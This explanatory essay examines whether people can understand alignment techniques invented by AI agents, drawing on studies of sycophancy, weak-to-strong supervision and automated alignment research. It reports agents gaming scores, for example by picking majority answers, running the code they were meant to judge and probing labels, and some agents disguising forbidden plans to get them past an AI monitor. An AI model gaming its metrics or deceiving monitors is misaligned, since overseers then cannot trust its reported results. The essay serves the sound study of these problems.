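# Can humans still understand and judge alignment research done by autonomous AI?

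## What does it mean to understand an alignment result?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend. It produces alignment techniques, which are methods for making a system behave that way or for showing whether it does. Developers need them because the training that makes a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) useful can also give it habits that nobody wanted. Until recently, people invented these techniques. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own, now invent some of them too, and people still have to decide whether to rely on the results. How well people need to understand a technique before relying on it depends on what "understand" means.

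One small, easy-to-follow technique aims to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave models 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time when the prompt contained no opinion, but the same models tended to switch to agreeing when the prompt came from a supposed professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum.

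Wei and colleagues' remedy was a short round of extra training. They took labelled examples from 17 public collections of text and turned each into a true or false claim, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They removed the claims that the model got wrong when asked about them with no opinion attached. They then paired each remaining claim with an invented person who agreed or disagreed with it, and trained the model to give the correct answer whatever that person thought. Afterwards the models repeated users' views on matters of opinion, such as politics, between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. The larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly, even when the user endorsed them.

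### Two plans for getting more of this work done

Few people can do research of this kind, and they do it slowly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes why that might matter. AI systems may soon speed up the building of more capable AI systems. If safety work still depends on scarce human researchers, it will fall behind unless the problem turns out to need little work or developers agree to slow down. Two plans are meant to supply the missing labour, and they differ in how they divide it between people and machines.

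One plan is to give alignment research to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose techniques, run experiments and report the results with little human direction. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe such a programme in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* in order to criticise it. Agents of one generation work with human researchers to develop techniques for the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the new system is to be dangerously misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. Early on, humans set the targets and judge what the results mean. Later, the agents also propose the measures and the lines of research, and the humans' role becomes roughly that of a funding body overseeing its grantees. Carlsmith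 points out that agents could match the best human researchers without a full "hand-off", in which humans no longer do anything meaningful to ensure the quality of the work. In an early version of such automated research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten unwanted behaviours of language models, including sycophancy, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy built on the 2023 technique.

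Under the predictor plan, a non-agentic AI answers questions with probabilities and explanations, while humans choose the questions and draw the conclusions. The main proposal is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which would be trained to explain observations instead of pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues want it partly as a check on the actions of agents and partly as a tool for human scientists, including AI safety researchers. One motive is speed. Another is that they regard very capable agents as the main danger, so using such agents for the research would create some of the risk it is supposed to remove. To study sycophancy, a researcher might ask how likely the 2023 training is to hold up when a user keeps arguing, ask for the reasons behind each step of the answer, and then decide what to test. The system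 could also help design the tests, since Bengio and colleagues describe how to turn its probabilities into experimental designs.

### Four grades of grasp

A person can understand the sycophancy result at four levels: they can repeat the procedure, confirm the score, explain why the technique works, or predict where it fails.

Repeating the experiment by Wei and colleagues takes ordinary engineering skill, because they published their code, their prompt template and the proportions of the training mix (five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data). Someone with no views about sycophancy could use these to train a model.

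To verify the score, a person gives the trained model the false sums and checks that the improvement is real. The checker also has to run the sums with no opinion in the prompt, because a model that cannot add will endorse false sums for reasons unrelated to flattery.

Explaining the result is harder. Wei and colleagues think the model learns that the truth of a claim does not depend on what the user believes. It can learn this rule only from claims it can already classify as true or false. On other claims the correct answer seems arbitrary, and the model may learn to answer at random once a user gives an opinion, so they filtered those claims out. They tested this idea by training with and without the filter. The model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) came close to a perfect score on the sums with full filtering and behaved erratically with none.

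That is decent evidence, but there is another possible explanation. In both the training examples and the false sums, a person gives a name, mentions an academic post and says whether he or she agrees with the claim. A model that had merely learned to skip such introductions could also do well on the sums. The two explanations lead to different predictions for cases the experiment did not cover. When a user brings up a mistaken opinion halfway through a conversation, the training should still help if the model has learned something about truth and belief, but not if it has learned to skip introductions. Someone who can say which will happen before anyone tries it has reached the fourth grade of understanding and can foresee where the technique fails.

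The smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters, improved by 8.8% on questions of opinion, more than the 62-billion-parameter model did, but it ended up agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues call this unexpected. They suggest that the model was too small to judge the claims in the first place, so the claims that passed the filter were mostly lucky guesses. This explanation gives reason to expect trouble with a small model, but it seems incomplete because it suggests random answers, and the model's answers were uniformly wrong. A developer who repeated the procedure on that model and confirmed its score on the opinion questions could have reported a good result for a model that endorsed every false sum in the test.

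The same thing can happen with a whole family of methods. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts, using its own outputs in place of human-written answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two of the methods are built to cancel the influence of a misleading cue. In one, the experimenter asks the model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and then trains it to respond in the same way to a user who says that he thinks the answer is 14. (The answer is 7.)

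The two methods that worked best against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, reduced it in 80% of runs. But all seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than better, improving it in 12% to 42% of runs. A developer could have repeatedly confirmed the gains on reward hacking without learning anything about the effect on sycophancy.

On Africa and Mani's explanation, consistency training should weaken brittle misbehaviour, which comes and goes as the prompt varies, and may strengthen stable misbehaviour. They formalise part of this idea. Many of these methods generate *k* candidate answers to a prompt, give each a score *s*, and train the model on the answer with the highest score. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is misaligned. Picking the top answer raises the rate of misalignment if η rises with *s*, and lowers it if η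 falls with *s*. In the first case, a larger *k* can only raise the rate further. A researcher can therefore estimate η before training and predict whether misalignment will increase or decrease.

When Africa and Mani checked, though, most of the changes appeared where η was roughly flat, so the choice of the top answer should have made little difference. Much of the effect seemed to come from any retraining on the models' own outputs. The proof therefore holds, but the mechanism it describes did not cause most of the changes. The faults in these models were also planted deliberately, and a model that became sycophantic through ordinary training may respond differently.

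Comprehension, as opposed to verification, means knowing why a technique works, and knowing it well enough to say where the technique would fail. It combines the third and fourth grades, since an explanation that supports no predictions is hard to tell apart from a plausible story. Legibility is a property of the work itself, namely how easily a competent person can follow and check it. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had to write a short paper on each method before testing it, setting out the motivation, the training objective and the data so that a person could follow what they had tried. That helps a reader get started, but legibility doesn't guarantee comprehension. The 2023 technique surprised its own inventors, even though its prompt template is only a few lines long and it is about as legible as a technique can be.

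### When nobody can run the real test

In much of engineering, confirmed scores are enough because engineers can test the property they care about. A car maker can find out whether a frame protects passengers by crashing some cars with dummies inside. Sycophancy about sums can also be tested directly, since researchers who doubt a model can give it more sums.

The central question in alignment is whether a very capable system would turn down a real opportunity to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can safely create such an opportunity and watch what the system does. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models with planted faults, and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how well this evidence predicts what the system would do given a real opportunity. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*,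 calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test on safe inputs but need good behaviour on dangerous ones, and they do not get another attempt after a full loss of control.

If the false sums had been too dangerous to try, the opinion questions would have been the only evidence about the 8-billion-parameter model, and it had improved more on those than a much larger model had. To see a reason for doubt, a person would have had to know that the training relies on the model being able to judge the claims, and notice that this one probably could not. A score on a substitute supports a conclusion about the real case only if there is some reason to expect the two to match, and finding that reason requires an explanation, which rerunning the substitute does not provide.

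Carlsmith does not think the problem has to be hard in every case. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first try that mattered. An AI system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. He expects that very large programmes of behavioural testing could reveal a great deal about AI systems even if their internal workings stay opaque.

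These are fair points, and they suggest that understanding a result need not mean reading a network neuron by neuron, but they don't show that scores are enough. We trust a friend because we have long experience of how people behave, and we trust a rocket because we know the physics. Carlsmith also notes that fewer tests are safe to run as systems become more capable, and that each move to a new kind of dangerous situation is a new first try.

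### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and tasks that are hard to supervise

Whether anyone can tell if a person or an agent has explained a result correctly depends partly on whether the task is crisp or fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues take this distinction from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic and drew it in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

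Fuzziness alone is often harmless. People recognise pictures of buses without trouble, even though it is difficult to write down what makes something a picture of a bus. The difficult class is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but when they all lean the same way, it mostly increases confidence in the shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted without good evidence.

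Repeating the sycophancy training and confirming its score are mostly crisp tasks, though they take some judgement, for instance about how to word the user's opinion. Explaining the result is fuzzy. Foresight can be crisp or fuzzy. A prediction about how a model will answer false sums becomes crisp as soon as someone tests the model on them. But an overall safety assessment also contains predictions about what a system would do with a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and these stay fuzzy as long as nobody dares to run the test.

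Researchers disagree about how much of alignment falls into the difficult class. Bowkis and colleagues include two unavoidable tasks in it, deciding what the substitutes show and combining many related pieces of evidence into one assessment. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and have a good record of judging the answer. He worries more about conceptual research, where neither experiment nor proof can settle much and people have to rely on thinking the questions over.

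Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), reports that his team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. He also argues that many areas of alignment already have usable measures, and that decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. The argument about time seems weak as a reassurance, because deciding whether the evidence is good enough to release a system might take only an afternoon, yet everything else depends on that decision.

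### The same question for both plans

When an agent delivers a finished technique with code and a score, people can easily repeat the procedure and confirm the result. The agent can also explain the technique. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment is their own field. He is less optimistic about systems well beyond that level, and compares the work to improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. A predictor supplies explanations from the outset, but a person can find an explanation convincing and still be unable to do anything with it except repeat it. For either plan, we therefore need to find out whether people who have worked with the system can correctly predict where a new technique will fail before anyone has tried it there.

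People may not need to understand an alignment result in order to accept it. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone with strong evidence that a researcher, human or machine, is reliable might reasonably accept a result she does not understand. If that works in alignment, a confirmed score from a trustworthy source could be enough. But most of the evidence of reliability will come from tasks on which people can check the answers. Someone then has to predict how the researcher will do on tasks where people cannot check them, which takes the same kind of foresight as understanding a result, applied to the researcher.

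So we need to ask what level of understanding each plan leaves people with, and whether that is enough for the decision they face. A confirmed score and some attention to complaints may well be enough for a chatbot that flatters its users, but it is much less clear that they would be enough for a system that could cause serious harm the first time the score was misleading.

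## Do people understand the methods that agents have produced so far?

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two studies of automated alignment researchers in April and August 2026. In both, the agents had a score to improve and found methods that improved it a great deal. The write-ups describe some of these methods in enough detail for an outsider to ask which of the four levels of understanding a reader can reach: repeating a method, confirming its score, explaining why it works, or predicting where it fails.

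### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, a small stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, takes the human's role and labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model, the student, must learn from those labels and outperform the teacher. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion.

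The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let *w* be the teacher's accuracy, *c* the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy after training with only the weak teacher's help. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, then a student score of 65% with the teacher's labels is a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

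Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code, and a remote server scored their predictions. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning four published methods. According to Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting directions converged on a few similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the humans.

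The 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods using the same data they were scored on. For better evidence, Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on checking mathematical answers and checking computer code, which the agents had not worked on. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made performance on code worse.

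Even a good score on new questions can mislead. When agents worked directly on maths and code, they found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Some tricks of this kind also worked on the harder questions Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

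None of the researchers predicted these tricks, but they recognised them once they saw what the agents had done, and Anthropic reports disqualifying the entries. Someone with only a modest understanding of the task can see that picking the most common answer uses nothing from the teacher, though nobody could have learned this from a score.

### Overlap Density, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple, but call some "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. The method selects which of the teacher's labels to learn from.

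1. For each training example, take the list of numbers (the embedding) that a layer of the strong model produces when it reads the example. The strong model has had no training on the task yet.
2. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the teacher's label from the embedding, using only part of the data, and apply it to the rest. Rotate until every example has had its turn. An example gets a high mark if its label was easy to predict.
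3. Find the examples with the most similar embeddings. The mark is the share of these neighbours to which the teacher gave the same label.
4. Measure how close the neighbours are. Examples in crowded regions get a higher mark.
5. Look at how sure the teacher was. The best mark goes to labels about which it was roughly 89% confident, with lower marks for near-certainty and for guesses.
6. Put the four marks on a common scale and add them up, with weights. Keep the better half of the examples, balanced between the two possible labels, and train the strong model on the teacher's labels for that half.

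The total is *z*(probe) + *w*₂ *z*(smoothness) + *w*₃ *z*(density) + *w*₄ *z*(entropy), where *z* rescales each mark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 89% figure comes from the entropy term, which is largest when the teacher's uncertainty is half the maximum for a choice between two answers. This happens at a confidence of about 89%.

The pseudocode is about two dozen lines long, including comments, and someone who has taken a machine learning course could follow it. Every part of the method is standard. Wen and colleagues don't explain why they call it alien, but presumably they mean that no person would have thought of combining these parts.

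A reader can repeat the method and confirm its score using the published code, which settles details that the pseudocode leaves open. Explaining why the method works is harder, though part of the explanation is easy to guess. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered at random, a wrongly labelled example will tend to have neighbours with the opposite label, and steps 2 and 3 will count against it. This doesn't explain why crowded regions should help, or why the teacher should be fairly confident but not too confident.

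A comment in the pseudocode does give a reason for the confidence rule: very confident labels may reflect a shortcut, and very uncertain ones are noise. But MDL Curriculum, another method from the same study, relies on nearly the opposite idea. It first trains the student only on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, on the theory that these carry the most signal. It scored 0.68. Both methods easily beat the human baseline and both reasons are plausible, so we can't tell from the scores whether either reason is correct. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually removed parts of a method to see whether they mattered, but don't report those results for Overlap Density.

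The partial explanation suggests that the method should do badly with a teacher whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the teacher always prefers the longer reply. The strong model's embeddings probably reflect length too, so the wrong labels would be easy to predict and would agree with their neighbours. Overlap Density would then keep them, and might even favour them. The teacher in this experiment stands in for humans, whose judgement Bowkis and colleagues expect to be systematically flawed on the hardest alignment tasks. Wen and colleagues report no experiment that tests this prediction. A reader can therefore partly reach the fourth grade, but only by doing work that is missing from the write-up, and without knowing whether the prediction is right.

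### The method that did nothing for Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

The two accounts differ on which method this was. The technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78. The news post describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a press account, also reports that the "best method" failed. The technical report is more specific, and it lists another method that scored 0.93, so EM Posterior can't have been the most effective one. If the technical report is right about which method was tried, the null result provides little evidence about the one that reached 0.97.

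EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's labels, where Overlap Density only selects among them. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly the model leans towards one of them. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. Then it combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(true label | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | true label) × P(true label | strong model's leanings).

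The method trains the student on the resulting probabilities, updates them with the trained student's own predictions, and goes through this cycle twice.

If the strong model has almost no preference between the two answers, the last factor is close to one half for both. The result then favors whichever answer the teacher favored, provided that the teacher is better than chance, so no label gets corrected. Wen and colleagues explain the Sonnet 4 trial similarly, saying that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to drive corrections. They suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly. For example, they had the model answer with only a single letter, without reasoning first.

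Someone with a fourth-grade understanding of EM Posterior could have predicted the null result by looking at the strength of those preferences before training anything. The transfer tests also offered a hint. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to that method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were poor on code. Neither account mentions anyone predicting the Sonnet 4 result. The confirmed score of 0.78 did not signal it, and the explanation, though not difficult, seems to have come afterwards. Wen and colleagues also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

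Wen and colleagues conclude that humans can still understand the agents' ideas. The ideas draw on familiar material, such as consistency checks and probability theory, and the researchers say they spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than they would have spent inventing them. Anthropic agrees that people can still interpret what the agents did and why, but warns of a future "alien science" that they could not.

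After working through Overlap Density, it is easy to believe that people can understand what the methods do. It seems less certain that they understand why the methods work. The claim about how long understanding takes doesn't include a count of hours, and it comes from people who had chosen the problem, built the tests and tuned the earlier methods themselves. An outsider would probably need longer.

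### A paper for every method

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, made legibility a requirement. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked on each of the ten unwanted behaviours for up to 48 hours. Training a small open model with each method was limited to about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests.

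A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve on even one test scores zero. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each behaviour closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). The top method for every behaviour also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every behaviour in audits with Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to invent scenarios and try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

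The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, so each method came with a short "mini-paper". Chen and colleagues froze the text before training so the agent couldn't invent a reason afterwards to suit the score. An AI monitor checked the code for rule violations, such as training on data from stronger models. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run.

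If the monitor is reliable, these checks help a lot with the first grade of understanding, because a reader can trust the mini-paper to describe what the program does. But comparing the paper with the code can't show that the motivation is right. The agent also writes the paper before the experiment, so its explanation is a guess about what will happen, and remains a guess after the experiment is scored.

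The agents also had a reason to write persuasively, since they needed the monitor's approval to train anything. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in eight of those the agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the eight methods reached the top three for its behaviour. Most of the other cheating was rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Deceptive write-ups therefore seem rare, but the count relies on the agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and Anthropic notes that future models might not.

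Chen and colleagues present the best human idea for reducing deception alongside the best method from an agent. Both use a model's own answers to train it to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. The human's title more or less describes this approach, but the agent's title begins "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", and its abstract takes a few readings to understand.

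The agent builds pairs of prompts that differ only in one planted claim, for example that the capital of Australia is Sydney in one and Canberra in the other. The model learns to correct the false claim and to continue from the true one. The agent argues that this forces the model to respond based on whether a claim is true, whereas simpler training might only teach it to contradict whatever a user adds.

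The agent's explanation may be right, but the planted claims come from a fixed list of about 50 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so the model might instead learn something narrower about claims of that sort. The method also mixes in several other kinds of training example, any of which might account for much of the gain. The improvement on the hidden test makes a very narrow lesson less likely, but it doesn't show that the agent's explanation is correct. Chen and colleagues repeat that explanation when they compare the two ideas, and they report no experiment that would distinguish it from the alternatives.

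For sycophancy, an experiment helps explain why the agents' methods worked. It repeated the agents' search with some techniques forbidden. When the agents could build any data they liked but could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Also allowing self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. Without these restrictions, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap. That method created the better-behaved version by pushing the model's internal activity away from flattery.

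This shows which part of the method produces most of the effect, something a mini-paper written before the results could not have shown. The evidence covers one behaviour in one small model, with one run per restriction.

### Readable because familiar

Chen and colleagues found that agents working on the same behaviour mostly settled on one kind of training, usually the one that dominates the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the 2023 technique and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one of them. This helps explain why the methods are readable, since someone who knows the earlier human research already understands most of what the agent is doing.

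Knowing a technique well doesn't guarantee that people can predict its results well, though. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an earlier agent that repairs safety failures by ordinary fine-tuning. For comparison, they also tested the 2023 sycophancy technique, which is well known and whose every step is public. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse after they trained it on the 2023 data, both on their own tests and on a public one. They used settings that they had tuned for different data, so this may be unfair to the 2023 technique.

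Methods could also become harder to read as agents refine them, but the two Anthropic studies differ on whether complexity keeps rising. Wen and colleagues counted lines of code and pseudocode and had Claude rate the code's complexity. All three measures rose at first and then levelled off, while the PGR kept climbing. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of each mini-paper from 1 to 100, where anything above 80 means six or more interacting parts. Those ratings rose within the run for every behaviour. The difference may not mean much, because the studies covered different problems and one rated programs while the other rated descriptions of them. Neither study reports checking whether people find the methods with higher ratings harder to understand.

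Chen and colleagues also found that the added complexity contributed little to scores. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. If so, a developer who wants a technique that people can understand could often choose a simpler one without losing much in score.

Researchers can also easily get the agents to move further from the literature. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let an agent train a method only if an AI judge with web access rated it surprising enough given earlier work. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the tests that the agents were optimising.

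In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, even though it scored higher on the tests. With one run for each behaviour, the difference could be luck. But readers need to understand the method in cases like this, because the worse method had the higher score and the published literature would have been less help than usual.

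### Inventing methods and reading them

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with people only at inventing methods. They recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten behaviours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours and could spend up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

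The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well they did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. The averages also exaggerate the agents' lead. For deception, Anthropic reports that on average the agents' runs closed 85% of the gap and the six human ideas closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

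In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Human insight may therefore add little to this kind of search. This result doesn't show whether humans can judge the methods that the agents produce, and nobody asked the 28 researchers to read those methods.

Neither Anthropic study reports testing whether independent readers understood the methods. Such a test would not be hard to design with the materials in the August study. Researchers could read its frozen mini-papers and predict which methods would hold up on the hidden test or in the audit.

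Such predictions could be more accurate than the scores. When Chen and colleagues audited four methods against deception from across the ranking, the one from the middle did about as well as the winner. The one from the bottom had a slightly positive score but left the model more deceptive than before training. In another experiment, agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is reading. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but −12% and 2% on two others. Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well such methods will generalise. Researchers who had read the papers and could pick out the methods that hold up would have shown that they understood them. If they did no better than chance, the methods would be "understandable" only in the sense that people can follow the steps.

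The question matters more for the study's final experiment, which was closer to how a company might use these agents. Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

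One person could read all 2,400 examples, but it is less obvious why so few nearly match a much larger training effort. The reason may be that they target the same ten behaviours that the audit scores, while the full training has to do much else. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. A developer deciding whether to replace part of the normal training with this dataset would want to know what that training does that the audit doesn't measure, and couldn't learn this by reading the examples.

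### Experts judging work on their own questions

In both Anthropic studies, methods were judged by a numerical score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied research that people have to judge. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

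The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each of two questions, plus computing time for experiments. They did nearly all the engineering without help. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed both results as they would conference submissions, and rejected them.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
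| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The clarity scores are low even though the agents had already rewritten their papers once, after Kirgis and colleagues found the originals inscrutable and asked for a rewrite. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The agents were much worse at arguing for a conclusion, as these two papers required, than at describing a procedure under a fixed list of sections, which was all the mini-papers in the August study required.

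The reviewers found flaws in the research even though it was badly written. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent concluded that no signal from inside the model would work after only a few had failed. Africa thought the agent had chosen its methods after the fact and hand-picked the traits it studied. Both objections are about whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and no automatic score was available for that.

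The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, who added a sense of which ones were fatal. The AI reviewers listed serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a reviewer objected to the foundations of the work, the agents tended to keep the design, narrow their claims and add caveats. This may be partly why the papers became so hard to read. One agent's own final review included a complaint about a 40-line block of hedged text that argued with hypothetical reviewers.

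They were less good at predicting what the agents would do. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. At least while agents are this new, that counts a little against Carlsmith's suggestion that people could accept results they don't understand based on evidence about the researcher.

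Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also already answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, so the poor quality probably wasn't specific to one system. But because both papers were bad, the reviews can only show that experts can recognise bad work on questions they know very well. The reviewers didn't see a good paper that used an unfamiliar method, or a polished one with a hidden mistake.

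Few results will be read by people this well prepared. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days. Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

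## Why might later methods be beyond human understanding, and can training prevent it?

People can follow the methods that agents have invented so far, but Wen and colleagues do not expect that to last. Under the heading "alien science", they forecast that agents optimised only for outcome rewards, which depend on the final score and not the reasoning behind it, will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Their agents already propose ideas that people would not have considered, which is part of the appeal, but rewarding only the score does nothing to keep those ideas understandable to humans. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", or making whatever change raises the score.

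That forecast takes up a few sentences at the end of a technical report. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue at greater length for a similar conclusion. They assume that the agents are not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent may occasionally exploit a flaw in a test, but it has no plan to sabotage the research. The researchers still expect its work to contain mistakes that reviewers miss and that are harder to find than the mistakes in human research.

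### What a score selects for

One of the agents' best methods from the April study, which recovered 93% of the performance gap, uses hill-climbing on a small scale. The method first trains the strong model briefly on the weak teacher's labels, favouring those that look reliable. It then makes small random changes to the model's parameters, moves the model towards the changes that raise a "fitness" score, and repeats.

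Take two chatbot replies, A and B, of which the model has to pick the better. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to A being better when A comes first, and *q* the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. The fitness is the average, over 200 examples, of

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|.

The left-hand factor is large when the model reaches the same verdict in both orders, and the right-hand factor is large when the model is confident. A model that always picks the first reply gets zero. But the formula doesn't measure whether the verdict is correct, so a model that always preferred the reply with more bullet points, and was certain about it, would get a perfect 1. The method therefore probably depends on the earlier training to make the model's judgments roughly right, and a teacher that consistently favors bullet points might make the method fail.

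A person can understand the rule that selects the random changes, but there isn't much to understand about any single change except that fitness went up. An outcome reward could select whole methods in the same way, keeping those that score well whether or not anyone can explain why they do.

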